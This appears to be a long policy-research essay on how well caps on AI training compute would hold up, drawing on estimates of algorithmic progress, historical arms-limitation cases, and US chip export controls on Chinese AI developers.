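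The catalogue covers only the successful experiments that researchers published. It leaves out failed attempts, later tests of whether a method works at larger scale, and research inside companies that don't publish. These omissions could be large, since experiments take up most of a developer's research compute. If most promising ideas fail, a cap on total research compute would block more than Barnett's count suggests. A cap on the size of individual training runs would not have this effect, because a developer could still run as many small experiments as it liked.

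The catalogue also leaves out post-training, in which developers refine a pretrained model. And it counts all innovations equally, regardless of how much each improved training, so half of the innovations could account for far more or far less than half of the gains.

### How fast compute requirements fall

Another measure of algorithmic progress is how much less training compute a developer needs each year to reach the same capability. Estimates of this yearly reduction range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold, largely because they measure different things.

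The standard estimate of algorithmic progress is threefold a year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which covers pretraining between 2012 and 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold, also from a 2024 study.

Estimates that include post-training are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fits a statistical model to the scores of many AI systems, and its main estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold a year. The paper also looks directly for models that matched earlier ones with less compute. Those comparisons give yearly reductions between twofold and 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, but the paper describes this method as quite unreliable. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about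 a fifth of the training compute. That would be a 244-million-fold improvement if extrapolated to a full year.

The highest estimates come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which finds catch-up progress of 16- to 60-fold a year for models released between 2023 and 2025. Catch-up progress means reaching a level that an earlier model has already reached. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews most of these estimates and arrives at about 10-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. It also warns that developers may tune their models to the tests, which would exaggerate progress.

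Controlled experiments give lower numbers. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) paired published model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from different years, and trained the combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP. Compute requirements fell only 1.57-fold a year. Over the whole period, better data reduced them by a factor of 12 and better models by a factor of 3.7. The training runs were very small and the tests fairly easy, so the experiment probably missed improvements that matter for larger models. At a somewhat larger scale, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training compute needed to match GPT-2 in predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

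The most recent estimate, from Tadepalli (2026), *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, is also about 2.5-fold, but it mainly concerns the compute needed to run a model. The paper pools four estimates and notes that existing sources differ by about a factor of ten. Such a rate describes how much work a developer can get from its chips under a training cap, but not how soon a dangerous model could be trained within the cap. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that several estimates of three- to fourfold a year agree only by coincidence. It attributes most of the savings in running models to distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a larger one.

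### How long a fixed cap holds

Suppose a dangerous capability currently requires 100 times more training compute than a cap allows. If the requirement falls by a factor a each year, it reaches the cap after ln 100 / ln a years. The table applies this formula to the training estimates.

| Yearly fall in required compute | What the estimate covers | Years until the cap stops protecting |
|---|---|---|
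| 1.57-fold | Public data and models in very small training runs | 10.2 |
| About 2.5-fold | Matching GPT-2 in text prediction | About 5 |
| 3-fold | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 4.2 |
| 6-fold | Mostly pretraining, with some post-training gains | 2.6 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI's best guess for all training | 2.0 |
| 16- to 60-fold | Catch-up with earlier models, 2023 to 2025 | 1.7 to 1.1 |

The catch-up rates may be too high for a capability that nobody has reached yet. Developers catch up partly by training on the outputs of stronger models, and if the cap works, there is no stronger model to learn from. Epoch AI similarly notes that distillation reduces the compute needed to match an existing model but doesn't let a developer surpass it with the same compute. The highest rates fit better if someone trained a dangerous model before the cap began, or trains one outside it, and others can use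 its outputs. For a new capability, rates between threefold and tenfold a year seem more plausible, which would keep the cap effective for two to four years.

A government could keep lowering the cap as methods improve, but small clusters that authorities don't monitor would still become more capable. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that inspectors would then have to look for smaller and smaller sites, and that developers might learn to link many permitted clusters over the internet.

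Barnett therefore expects that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would also have to restrict some research into algorithms. He proposes tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly, and notes that relatively few people can advance the leading models. These measures would help much less once AI systems could do the research themselves.

### Methods that pay off only at large scale

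The calculation assumes that algorithms improve at the same rate whether or not training runs keep growing. But some of the measured progress may come from the growth itself. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by removing known improvements from a small Transformer and measuring how much more compute it then needed. They also compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older type of neural network, at several sizes.

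Most individual improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and together they saved less than the product of their separate effects. Gundlach and colleagues could explain less than a hundredfold gain at small scale, even with generous allowances for better data and other changes they didn't test. The study behind the threefold rate had estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

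The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, however, grew with compute. At one level of performance in experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer, and at a higher level it needed 29 times as much. Extrapolating this trend to the training runs of 2023 suggests that the switch to Transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. A second change, training models on more data relative to their size, cut it by another factor of 3.7. Together, the two changes account for 88% of the total 3,360-fold gain on a logarithmic scale.

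If this is right, growth in training compute can look like progress in algorithms. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of models that all use the same modern design and differ only in how much compute developers train them with. The models' algorithms seem to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary Transformers. A cap that froze the size of training runs would immediately end this kind of progress, even though it wouldn't prevent any discoveries.

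The result also changes how to read Barnett's catalogue. Inventing the Transformer took little compute, so a cap at GPT-2's level would have allowed it, but developers would have missed most of its benefit. The experiments behind the change in training data took about 10^23 FLOP, far above that cap. Researchers under a cap may also reject a method that looks mediocre in small experiments but would have excelled in large ones. Gundlach and colleagues therefore think that limits on compute, including legal ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress, while Barnett expects only a modest effect.

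Scale-dependent methods can make the jump after a cap larger. In the earlier worked example, algorithms improved threefold a year during a two-year freeze, which left the developer a factor of 25 below trend. If a factor of 1.63 of that yearly progress came from scaling up known methods, new ideas would contribute only 1.84-fold a year during the freeze, and the developer would end up a factor of 66 below trend. It would already know the scale-dependent methods, though, and would regain their benefit as soon as it could use more compute. If it returned to trend in six months, it would grow at 4.1 times the trend rate over that period instead of 3.4 times. Progress from methods it had failed to discover would take longer to recover.

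The evidence for scale dependence is still thin. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the extrapolation to 2023 spans a roughly 100,000-fold increase in compute. The study included no experiments of its own on data, where Patel and Han found most of the gains. Epoch AI adds that AI capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, and considers better data a more likely explanation than scale-dependent methods. A freeze on run size would probably slow progress more than the simple calculation implies, but would not stop it.

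### Gains that need little new training compute

Developers can also improve a model without a larger pretraining run by using the refinements mentioned earlier, each of which can help as much as increasing training compute fivefold or more. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveyed such techniques and found that most were fairly cheap to add to a finished model.

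Since then, reasoning training has become a major part of AI development. Developers reward a model for solving problems correctly, and it learns to work through many intermediate steps before answering. In a 2025 article written with contributors from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model probably built on it. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on a test of graduate-level science questions and from 50% to 95% on difficult mathematics problems. The reasoning training probably used less than a tenth as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining, but part of the improvement came from letting o1 think for longer.

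According to a separate estimate, early reasoning models gained about as much on tests like these as they would have from ten times the training compute. A tenfold gain would use up half of the earlier example's hundredfold margin on a logarithmic scale, so at a rate of threefold a year the cap would hold for another 2.1 years instead of 4.2. But developers have already made this one-time gain. By 2025, compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, and Epoch AI expected that it could soon make up most of the total. If a cap counts all stages of training together, a developer already at the limit can do more reasoning training only by doing less pretraining.

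Other gains come from compute that the rules may not count. DistilBERT, an early language model made by distillation, kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute, excluding the compute used to train the larger model. Developers also use strong models to write training material for new ones. Generating this synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining. The EU AI Act counts such compute, but President Biden's executive order did not. Neither counts the compute used for reward models, which judge a model's answers during reasoning training.

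A cap on training compute gives developers a reason to move work to stages the cap doesn't cover. A company that trained a very large model before the cap could use it for years to teach smaller models that stay under the cap. This could bring the smaller models close to the large one's capability, but going much further would require new training methods or another source of feedback, such as problems whose answers a computer can check.

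Developers can also make a finished model more capable by giving it tools or more time on each problem, and a training cap doesn't limit these gains. Anthropic's Claude Code, for instance, lets a language model write and run software, which makes it a far better programmer without further training. Barnett suggests that governments would have to monitor the use of models if longer thinking alone could produce dangerous capabilities. Monitoring might be manageable if only large clusters have enough compute for that much thinking, since inspectors may already be watching them.

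If AI systems do research, reducing the compute each one needs also lets a company run more of them on the same chips. Tadepalli models progress with a fixed number of chips and human researchers, and finds a self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli warns against treating this share as a probability, and the simulations leave out any shortage of compute for training and experiments, which most caps would create. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a one-point rise in Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities now makes AI research about 9% more productive. In their model, acceleration sustains itself only if that figure exceeds 15%, but they think the effect has been growing.

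### What developers can use now and what they store

Under a cap on the size of training runs, developers would apply better data, more efficient reasoning training and better tools immediately, so the gains from these would not add to the jump in capability when the cap ended.

Other methods would be of little use until the cap ended. Patel and Han argue that the main value of better model designs has been to make large training runs possible, by preventing failures that appear only when developers train bigger models on more chips. Under a cap on training runs, engineers could keep developing such methods on the large clusters that serve customers, and could test them without completing a large run. When the cap ended, the company would have both the chips and the methods to use them. A cap on hardware would prevent more of this development, since many of these methods need thousands of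 chips for testing.

The amount of progress developers store up under a cap therefore depends on which kind of progress dominates. If most of it comes from better data, as Patel and Han's small experiments suggest, the cap limits capability less and less over time, and the jump when it ends is smaller. The cap stays effective for longer, and the jump is larger, if most progress comes from methods that pay off at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues believe. Patel and Han also think that filtering data may help large models less than small ones, and that curating a fixed amount of text can bring only limited gains. That would make the cap more effective in later years.

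### Who gains first when efficiency rises

Better algorithms and cheaper chips help large and small developers in different ways. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish an access effect from a performance effect. Through the access effect, more developers can afford a given level of performance. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Through the performance effect, a developer with a fixed budget can train a better model than before.

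Without a cap, the biggest spenders usually reach a new capability first, and others follow as costs fall. Pilz and colleagues see the time in between as a chance for the leading developers to test their models for dangers and build defences, for example by finding and fixing software flaws before weaker models can exploit them.

A cap on training runs shortens this interval, because the biggest spenders can no longer train larger models than others who can afford a run at the limit. When algorithms improve enough to make a dangerous capability possible under the cap, many developers may reach it at about the same time. More developers can also afford a run at the limit as chips get cheaper. If performance per dollar keeps improving by 49% a year, such a run will cost about a fifth as much after the 4.2 years in the threefold case. The leaders might still be ahead because of secret methods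 or large models trained before the cap.

Companies with the most compute would regain their advantage by withdrawing from the cap. A small developer that can't afford a run at the limit gains nothing by ignoring it, but a company with a hundred times more compute than the cap allows could use all of it, along with the methods that work best at large scale. The few organisations that own the most chips are therefore the most tempted to withdraw, and they are also the easiest for governments to watch.

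## History: technologies and weapons held back, then released

If developers usually catch up after a halt, the history of other technologies should include examples. In December 2023, Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts looked for some in his essay *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* and concluded that there were none.

### A search through several hundred graphs

Heninger's definition requires that something outside the technology, such as a war or a law, stop its progress. An important input, such as engines for cars or chips for AI, must keep improving in the meantime. When the halt ends, the better input must quickly bring the technology back to its old trend line. He excluded halts caused by technical difficulties because they provide little evidence about the effects of policy.

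Heninger took his graphs from two collections. One has 135 entries, most of which track a technology's cost and the quantity produced. The other, AI Impacts' own survey of sudden advances, supplied 21 case studies. He looked for graphs that showed a clear trend, then a flat stretch, then a fast return to the trend, and checked what had caused the flat stretch. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later permitted again.

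The land speed record came closest. It rose steadily until 1939, when the Second World War turned industry to other work. Drivers set no new record until 1947 and made no significant progress until 1963. Engineers had developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958. A jet car first broke the record in 1963, and within two years the record had climbed almost to the old trend line before progress stopped again.

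The recovery looks less dramatic if it started earlier. By the formula used earlier for compute, a full return within two years of a 24-year halt requires about 13 times the usual pace. If the recovery instead began in 1958, when the engines became available, it took seven years and required less than four times the usual pace. Heninger suspects that somebody would have built a jet car sooner if the record had mattered more, since even the most expensive cars cost only tens of millions of dollars. AI developers have far more money and much stronger reasons to hurry.

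Progress in optical cables and particle accelerators was also flat for stretches and then rapid, but for reasons internal to the technologies. For example, one generation of cables arrived late because it needed three separate changes to work together.

The bans were less informative. Americans drank less after Prohibition (1920 to 1933) than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper, but Heninger found no usable data on production costs. Biologists stopped all experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and resumed a year later under strict guidelines, so that ban never fully ended. Construction costs for nuclear power fell through the 1960s, until safety rules reversed the trend. Advocates hope that lighter rules would cut costs by a factor of ten, back to the level of the 1960s. Nobody expects costs to fall by a factor of about a million, which is what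 extending the old trend to the present would imply.

One reader drew the opposite lesson from the nuclear case. In this reader's view, the overhang is large because engineers have designed several generations of better reactors that hardly anyone has built. But recovery would take a very long time, because the industry has lost workers and factories and would have to replace them before it could grow quickly.

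Heninger offers three reasons why catch-up might be rare. First, governments seldom repeal a ban completely, and they often extend temporary ones. Second, a ban drives away investors and talented people, and the talented people are slower to return than the investors. Third, the input may improve more slowly once a major customer stops buying it, which is the same argument made about chip demand in the earlier debate over pauses.

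### How well the comparison fits AI

A commenter on the AI Impacts blog raised the main objection. Most technologies advance only as fast as people do research on the technology itself, so stopping that research builds up little potential for a sudden jump. In AI the bottleneck may be compute, which keeps getting cheaper whether or not anyone is training the largest models.

The objection considerably weakens the case for "No". Few of the several hundred graphs could have shown an overhang, because few of the technologies had both a halt imposed from outside and an input that kept improving. Land speed, alcohol and nuclear power are plausible candidates. One of these three shows a partial catch-up, another lacks the necessary data, and in the third the restriction has never ended. That is too little evidence to say how often catch-up happens when both conditions are present.

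But the objection applies to only part of AI progress. Better methods, which supplied about two fifths of the growth in the earlier worked example, need research, so they are more like other technologies. A pause that ended chip purchases would also be more like Heninger's other cases. If a cap left those purchases alone, it would be more like the case of the jet car, whose engines kept improving without help from racing drivers.

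### Navies between the wars

Another reader suggested that Heninger examine the treaties that limited navies between the two world wars. Heninger looked up each navy's total tonnage and saw possible catch-up by the United States, and perhaps by Italy, but not by any other great power. After consulting a naval-history blogger, he stopped trusting the figures, which mixed warships with support ships and active ships with reserves, and at some points seemed wrong by a factor of ten. *Power at Sea*, by Crisher and Souva, describes a dataset that covers the same years, 1865 to 2011, and counts only active warships. It might allow a better test, unless it is the dataset Heninger rejected.

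In the doubtful figures, US tonnage grew from about 2 million in 1940 to 11.3 million in 1945. The reader took this as a surge after the treaties. Another participant replied that the United States would have built many ships in any war with Japan, and that without the war it would not have had more than thirty large aircraft carriers in 1945. Heninger likewise thinks that tonnage mostly reflects how much a country chooses to spend on its navy.

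The dates of the treaties and individual ships are more reliable. Five powers signed the Washington treaty on 6 February 1922. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, according to Naval Gazing (2018). The signatories stopped building battleships for ten years, and afterwards could replace old ones only with ships of up to 35,000 tons carrying guns of up to 16 inches. The London treaty of 1930 extended limits to smaller warships. It gave Japan about 70% of American strength in these classes overall, but little more than 60% in heavy cruisers, according to a U.S. Naval Institute history of the treaties.

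Many Japanese admirals considered these ratios dangerous and humiliating. In *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, Secretary of State Hull (1934) acknowledged Japan's notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, which by its own rules stayed in force until 31 December 1936. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito assured the Americans that his government had no intention of enlarging its navy. At the last London conference, Japan demanded equality with the other two leading navies, and its delegates walked out on 15 January 1936 when they did not get it.

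Japan had battleship designs and working shipyards ready when the treaty ended. Its naval architects sketched some two dozen versions of a giant battleship while the treaty still applied, and Navypedia, a reference site run by enthusiasts, reports that the navy ordered the first two ships in 1937. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute (1951) describes how the yards stayed busy throughout the treaty years building cruisers, destroyers, carriers and submarines. In February 1936, the United Press Association's *WORLD'S BIGGEST WARSHIP FOR JAPAN* reported rumours that Japan would begin surprise construction when the treaty ended, but British officials doubted that Japan could afford a huge programme.

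Building was slow even with designs and yards ready. Workers at Kure laid the keel of the first giant battleship, *Yamato*, on 4 November 1937, ten months after the treaty expired, and finished the ship on 16 December 1941, according to *Yamato class battleships*. Rivals therefore had almost five years from the end of the treaty, and almost seven from Japan's notice, before *Yamato* was ready.

The United States started early and used the time well. Its fleet was below the treaty limits in the early 1930s because Congress had been unwilling to pay for more ships. *Peacetime Naval Rearmament, 1933–39* (McGrath, 2019) dates the navy's revival to 1933, three years before the treaties lapsed. In 1934 Congress approved more than a hundred ships. Barrett reports in *An Analysis of the Causal Factors Behind the United States Navy's Warship-Building* that the US Navy had 343 warships in service and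 another 344 under construction when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Barrett adds that a destroyer could take less than a year to build but a battleship or carrier took more than three, so the large ships that joined the fleet in 1942 and 1943 came from decisions made before the war.

Japan left the agreement, but the United States had far more capacity to expand its shipbuilding. In 1940, Japanese yards produced nearly half as much naval tonnage as American ones. By 1944 they produced a twelfth as much, even though their own output had grown more than fivefold. Prime Minister Hamaguchi had warned in 1930 that without a compromise Japan would face an arms race it could not win. A party considering withdrawal from a limit has to compare how fast it can expand with how fast the others can.

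Battleships did not jump above their earlier trend after the treaty. *Yamato* carried 18-inch guns and displaced about 64,000 tons, nearly twice the old limit. But Britain and Japan had drawn up plans for 18-inch-gun battleships of around 48,000 tons by 1921, before the treaty stopped them. The largest warships had more than doubled in size between 1906 and 1920, and at that rate they would have reached about 150,000 tons by 1941. The treaty seems to have delayed the biggest guns by at least a decade, and battleships afterwards caught up with the earlier trend only partly, if at all.

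The signatories also responded to the limits differently. American admirals could not build more battleships or fortify Pacific islands, so they developed better carriers and longer-range submarines. The U.S. Naval Institute history credits the treaties and tight budgets together with making them more inventive. Japan's admirals spent heavily on a few enormous battleships and neglected defences against submarines. This gives some support to the idea that a cap makes people work harder on whatever it does not restrict, and in this case the substitutes mattered more than the ships the treaty had held back.

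### The nuclear test moratorium

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in the autumn of 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban in Geneva, though no treaty required them to stop. At the end of 1959, President Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to give notice first. France, which had not joined the moratorium, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. At the end of August 1961, the Soviet government announced that it would test again, and it did so on 1 September.

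| Year | Soviet tests | US tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 6 | 18 |
| 1956 | 9 | 18 |
| 1957 | 16 | 32 |
| 1958 | 34 | 77 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 59 | 10 |
| 1962 | 79 | 96 |

The Soviet Union carried out its 1961 tests in about nine weeks, at nearly ten times the 1958 rate. Its weapons laboratories had kept designing devices throughout the moratorium and had a backlog to test. According to the physicist Andrei Sakharov, Nikita Khrushchev told the bomb designers in July 1961 that tests would resume that autumn. President Kennedy said in March 1962 that the Soviet Union had prepared in secret for many months, and that the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspection.

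The Soviet Union had planned its withdrawal from the moratorium, so it was able to resume testing almost immediately. The United States exploded a device underground two weeks later, on 15 September 1961, but needed until late April 1962 to begin a new series of tests in the atmosphere. During the moratorium, the Los Alamos laboratory had secretly run safety experiments with tiny nuclear yields, much as AI researchers could run small experiments under a cap on large ones.

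The Soviet Union carried out 138 tests from 1959 to 1962, or 34.5 a year, almost exactly its 1958 rate. Measured against that rate, it had made up the tests it missed by the end of 1962. It did so in sixteen months, testing at about three times the 1958 rate. The 1958 rate is a debatable standard, because all three powers had hurried to finish tests before the moratorium began, which raised that year's totals. But the number of Soviet tests had been growing by half or more every year since 1955, and continued growth would have produced well over 138. The United States averaged 26.5 tests a year from 1959 to 1962, far below its 1958 total and also below its 1957 total.

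One Soviet bomb was larger than the earlier trend would have predicted. The record yield for a Soviet test rose from 0.4 megatons in 1953 to 2.9 megatons in 1957, which was still the record when the moratorium began. At that pace, it would have reached around 20 megatons by late 1961, though an extrapolation from so few tests is very rough. On 30 October 1961, a Soviet aircraft dropped a bomb of about 50 megatons. The bomb was too big to be of much military use, and Khrushchev wanted it largely for its political effect.

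This is hardly a jump when measured over four years, but it is a very large one when measured from the day the moratorium ended. The second measure was the one that mattered to the other parties, because they had no time to respond before the Soviet series was largely over. By then, the Soviet weapons designers had learned what they wanted to know. The surge did not last. In August 1963 the three powers signed a treaty against tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and none of them has tested in any of those environments since.

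### Iran's enrichment limits

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is closer to a compute cap, because its negotiators chose the limits to guarantee a certain amount of time to respond. They measured this by breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Building a usable weapon would take longer. Before the agreement, American officials estimated breakout time at two to three months, and they wanted at least a year.

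Natural uranium contains less than 1% of the isotope uranium-235, and a bomb normally needs about 90%. Centrifuges raise the share in stages. Enriching enough natural uranium for one bomb takes roughly 5,000 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment effort. The 2015 nuclear agreement let Iran enrich with 5,060 first-generation centrifuges, each of which does a little under one unit a year, so together they would need about 13 months to produce enough for a bomb. Iran could also hold 300 kg of uranium compound enriched to 3.67%, which would shorten the time slightly.

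The Iran nuclear agreement took effect in January 2016. Iran removed about 13,000 centrifuges and sent about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia, but it kept much of the means to produce more. Most of the removed centrifuges went into storage under international inspection instead of being destroyed. Iran's engineers kept their knowledge and could continue limited research on advanced centrifuges that do several times as much work as the first generation.

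President Trump took the United States out of the agreement on 8 May 2018. Iran stayed within the limits for another year, then passed both the 300 kg limit and the 3.67% limit in July 2019. It began enriching to 20% in January 2021 and to 60% that April. In early 2021, Antony Blinken, President Biden's secretary of state, put breakout time at three or four months. In February 2023 Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, said breakout time had fallen from about 12 months in 2018 to about 12 days.

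Iran therefore took about a year and a half from its first breach to come close to its position before the agreement, and another two years to go far beyond it. It could probably have moved faster. It took many of these steps to gain leverage over sanctions, so the dates reflect the pace it chose and give only an upper limit on the time it needed. Inspectors reported the early breaches within days, so other governments had plenty of warning, but they could not agree on a response that stopped Iran.

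The fall in Iran's breakout time to 12 days looks more sudden than the work that led to it. Enriching uranium to 60% takes about 99% of the effort needed to reach weapons grade. As Iran accumulated this material, its breakout time depended less on its number of centrifuges and more on how long the final step would take. A cap on AI chips could fail in a similar way if a developer secretly completed most of a large training run and needed only a short final stage to make the model useful.

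It is hard to say whether Iran's surge exceeded the earlier trend. Iran had never enriched uranium beyond 20% before the agreement, so enriching to 60% was new. But it had also increased its installed centrifuges from about 3,000 in late 2007 to about 19,000 in 2013. If it had kept adding them, breakout time might have fallen to a few weeks well before 2023. The agreement most likely delayed that point by several years, and the dates give no evidence that Iran ended up further ahead than it would have been without limits.

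By May 2025, international inspectors estimated that Iran had more than 400 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for several bombs if enriched further. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment sites in June.

### What so few cases can't show

These limits are famous because a party left them dramatically, so we can't use them to estimate how often limits end that way. A fair sample would also include the 1963 treaty on atmospheric tests and the rules on recombinant DNA, neither of which has produced a surge. We also can't estimate the size of a future surge by comparing the three weapons programmes, because a battleship, a test series and a stock of uranium have no common unit.

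It is also hard to tell whether the limits caused the surges that followed, because we cannot observe the same rivalries without them. Japan left the naval treaties while it was preparing to expand in Asia, and the Soviet Union resumed tests during a crisis over Berlin. Governments that feel threatened are more likely both to abandon a limit and to build weapons quickly, so the surges might have come without the limits.

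The differences in recovery time are better evidence, because they follow from what each party still had to build. Japan had to construct ships, which took years, while the Soviet Union had finished devices ready to explode. A developer with idle or reassigned chips would be closer to the Soviet position. However, none of these cases involved a technology that could help design its successors. If AI systems can do much of the research that follows a cap, the recovery could speed up as it goes along.

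## Observation: AI developers cut off from chips

Chinese AI developers have worked under something close to a compute cap since October 2022, when the US government began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. Unlike Japan under the naval treaties or the Soviet Union under the test moratorium, they never agreed to this cap and can't lift it. The cap limits the chips they can get but not the size of their training runs.

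### From buying chips to renting them

BIS, the Bureau of Industry and Security in the US Commerce Department, issued the first controls on 7 October 2022 and tightened them a year later. They restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and to manufacture its own. The 2023 rule covered exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not address whether a foreign data centre could rent out its chips to such a company. BIS had earlier advised that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside the export rules, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

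Chinese companies therefore rented the chips they couldn't buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as demand in China fell. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* (January 2025), the chip analyst Dylan Patel said that Malaysia was adding about three gigawatts of data centres over a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He thought much of it was for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and other Chinese companies.

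A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this renting, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives a Chinese company access to more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad if their owner starts renting them to such a company.

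The threshold is low compared with the 10^20 FLOP/s that proposals for cluster limits often mention. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second in the number format commonly used for training, so 750 of them reach less than 1% of that figure. By Epoch AI's compute estimates, 750 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would need more than seven months to train Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, and about seven years to train OpenAI's GPT-5. The rule adds up the capacity of data centres that share workloads, though it seems to allow renting several small, separate clusters. These would be enough for many experiments but not for one large training run.

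### Delays at Z.AI and Moonshot

A week after the rule took effect, Reuters reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) that the Beijing company Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, had missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. The company then hoped to finish the model by the end of the year, but a person familiar with the matter said the new restrictions could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

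Moonshot is more exposed because it rents the computing power for training and prefers foreign providers. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. Internally, it expects the usual six months between major models to become twelve or more if it loses foreign computing entirely, and capacity in China couldn't make up the shortfall. Kimi K4 might then appear around the middle of 2027 instead of in January.

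These are forecasts from anonymous sources, and neither company responded to Reuters. Data centres that were already renting chips to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain licences, so many could continue until mid-February 2027. Moonshot is also looking for more capacity in Europe.

GLM-5.5 was already late before the new rule. One source blamed the delay partly on American companies' increasingly effective measures to stop rivals from distilling their models. These measures had also slowed Moonshot. Moonshot and GLM's developer were losing access to stronger models at about the same time as they faced losing chips, so it will be hard to separate the two effects even after the new models appear.

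Release dates are also a crude measure of progress. While GLM-5.5 was late, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company claims a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times larger. If so, Z.AI still made some progress while the larger model was delayed.

### How far behind constrained developers are

Another way to look for the effect of chips is to measure how far Chinese models trail American ones. On Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests, every leading model since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen.

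Other estimates compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones. Many of the best open models are now Chinese. For each day in a period, Epoch AI takes the best open model and finds the last date when the best closed model was not significantly better. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) instead compares models on hacking tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a second estimate for hacking.

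| Comparison | Models or period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models, general index (Epoch AI) | January 2023 to October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Open and closed models, general index (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Open and closed models, hacking (AISI) | Open models released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Open and closed models, hacking (AISI) | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
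| Open and closed models, hacking (Epoch AI) | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The four-month estimate is probably too low. It becomes six months if the open model must score higher than the closed one. The average gap was 8 points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Developers of open models may also tune them to public tests more heavily than developers of closed models do. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post that compares public tests with private ones, finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

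None of these estimates isolates the effect of chips. OpenAI and Google also publish open models, while Alibaba keeps some of its strongest models closed, so whether a model is open doesn't show whether its developer is short of chips. If Meta stops publishing its best models, the measured lag can grow even if nobody's hardware changes. American companies sometimes delay or withhold their strongest models, which makes the lag look shorter. Nobody knows how Chinese developers would have done without export controls. They might still have trailed by several months, or they might have taken the lead.

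AISI's two estimates show that open models' lag in hacking ability shrank between 2025 and mid-2026 although the chip controls remained in force, so something else must have helped the open models. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the large advances that two closed models made in April 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3 later beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin in a joint British and American evaluation, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

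### Making up for missing compute

Training compute shows the constraint more directly. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024. Thirteen months later, Moonshot used less than twice as much for Kimi K2.5, 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, whereas training compute for leading models worldwide grows about fivefold a year. Yet K2.5 scores 15 points higher than V3 on the index. It is within two points of GPT-5, which was released nearly six months earlier and probably took about ten times as much compute to train as K2.5.

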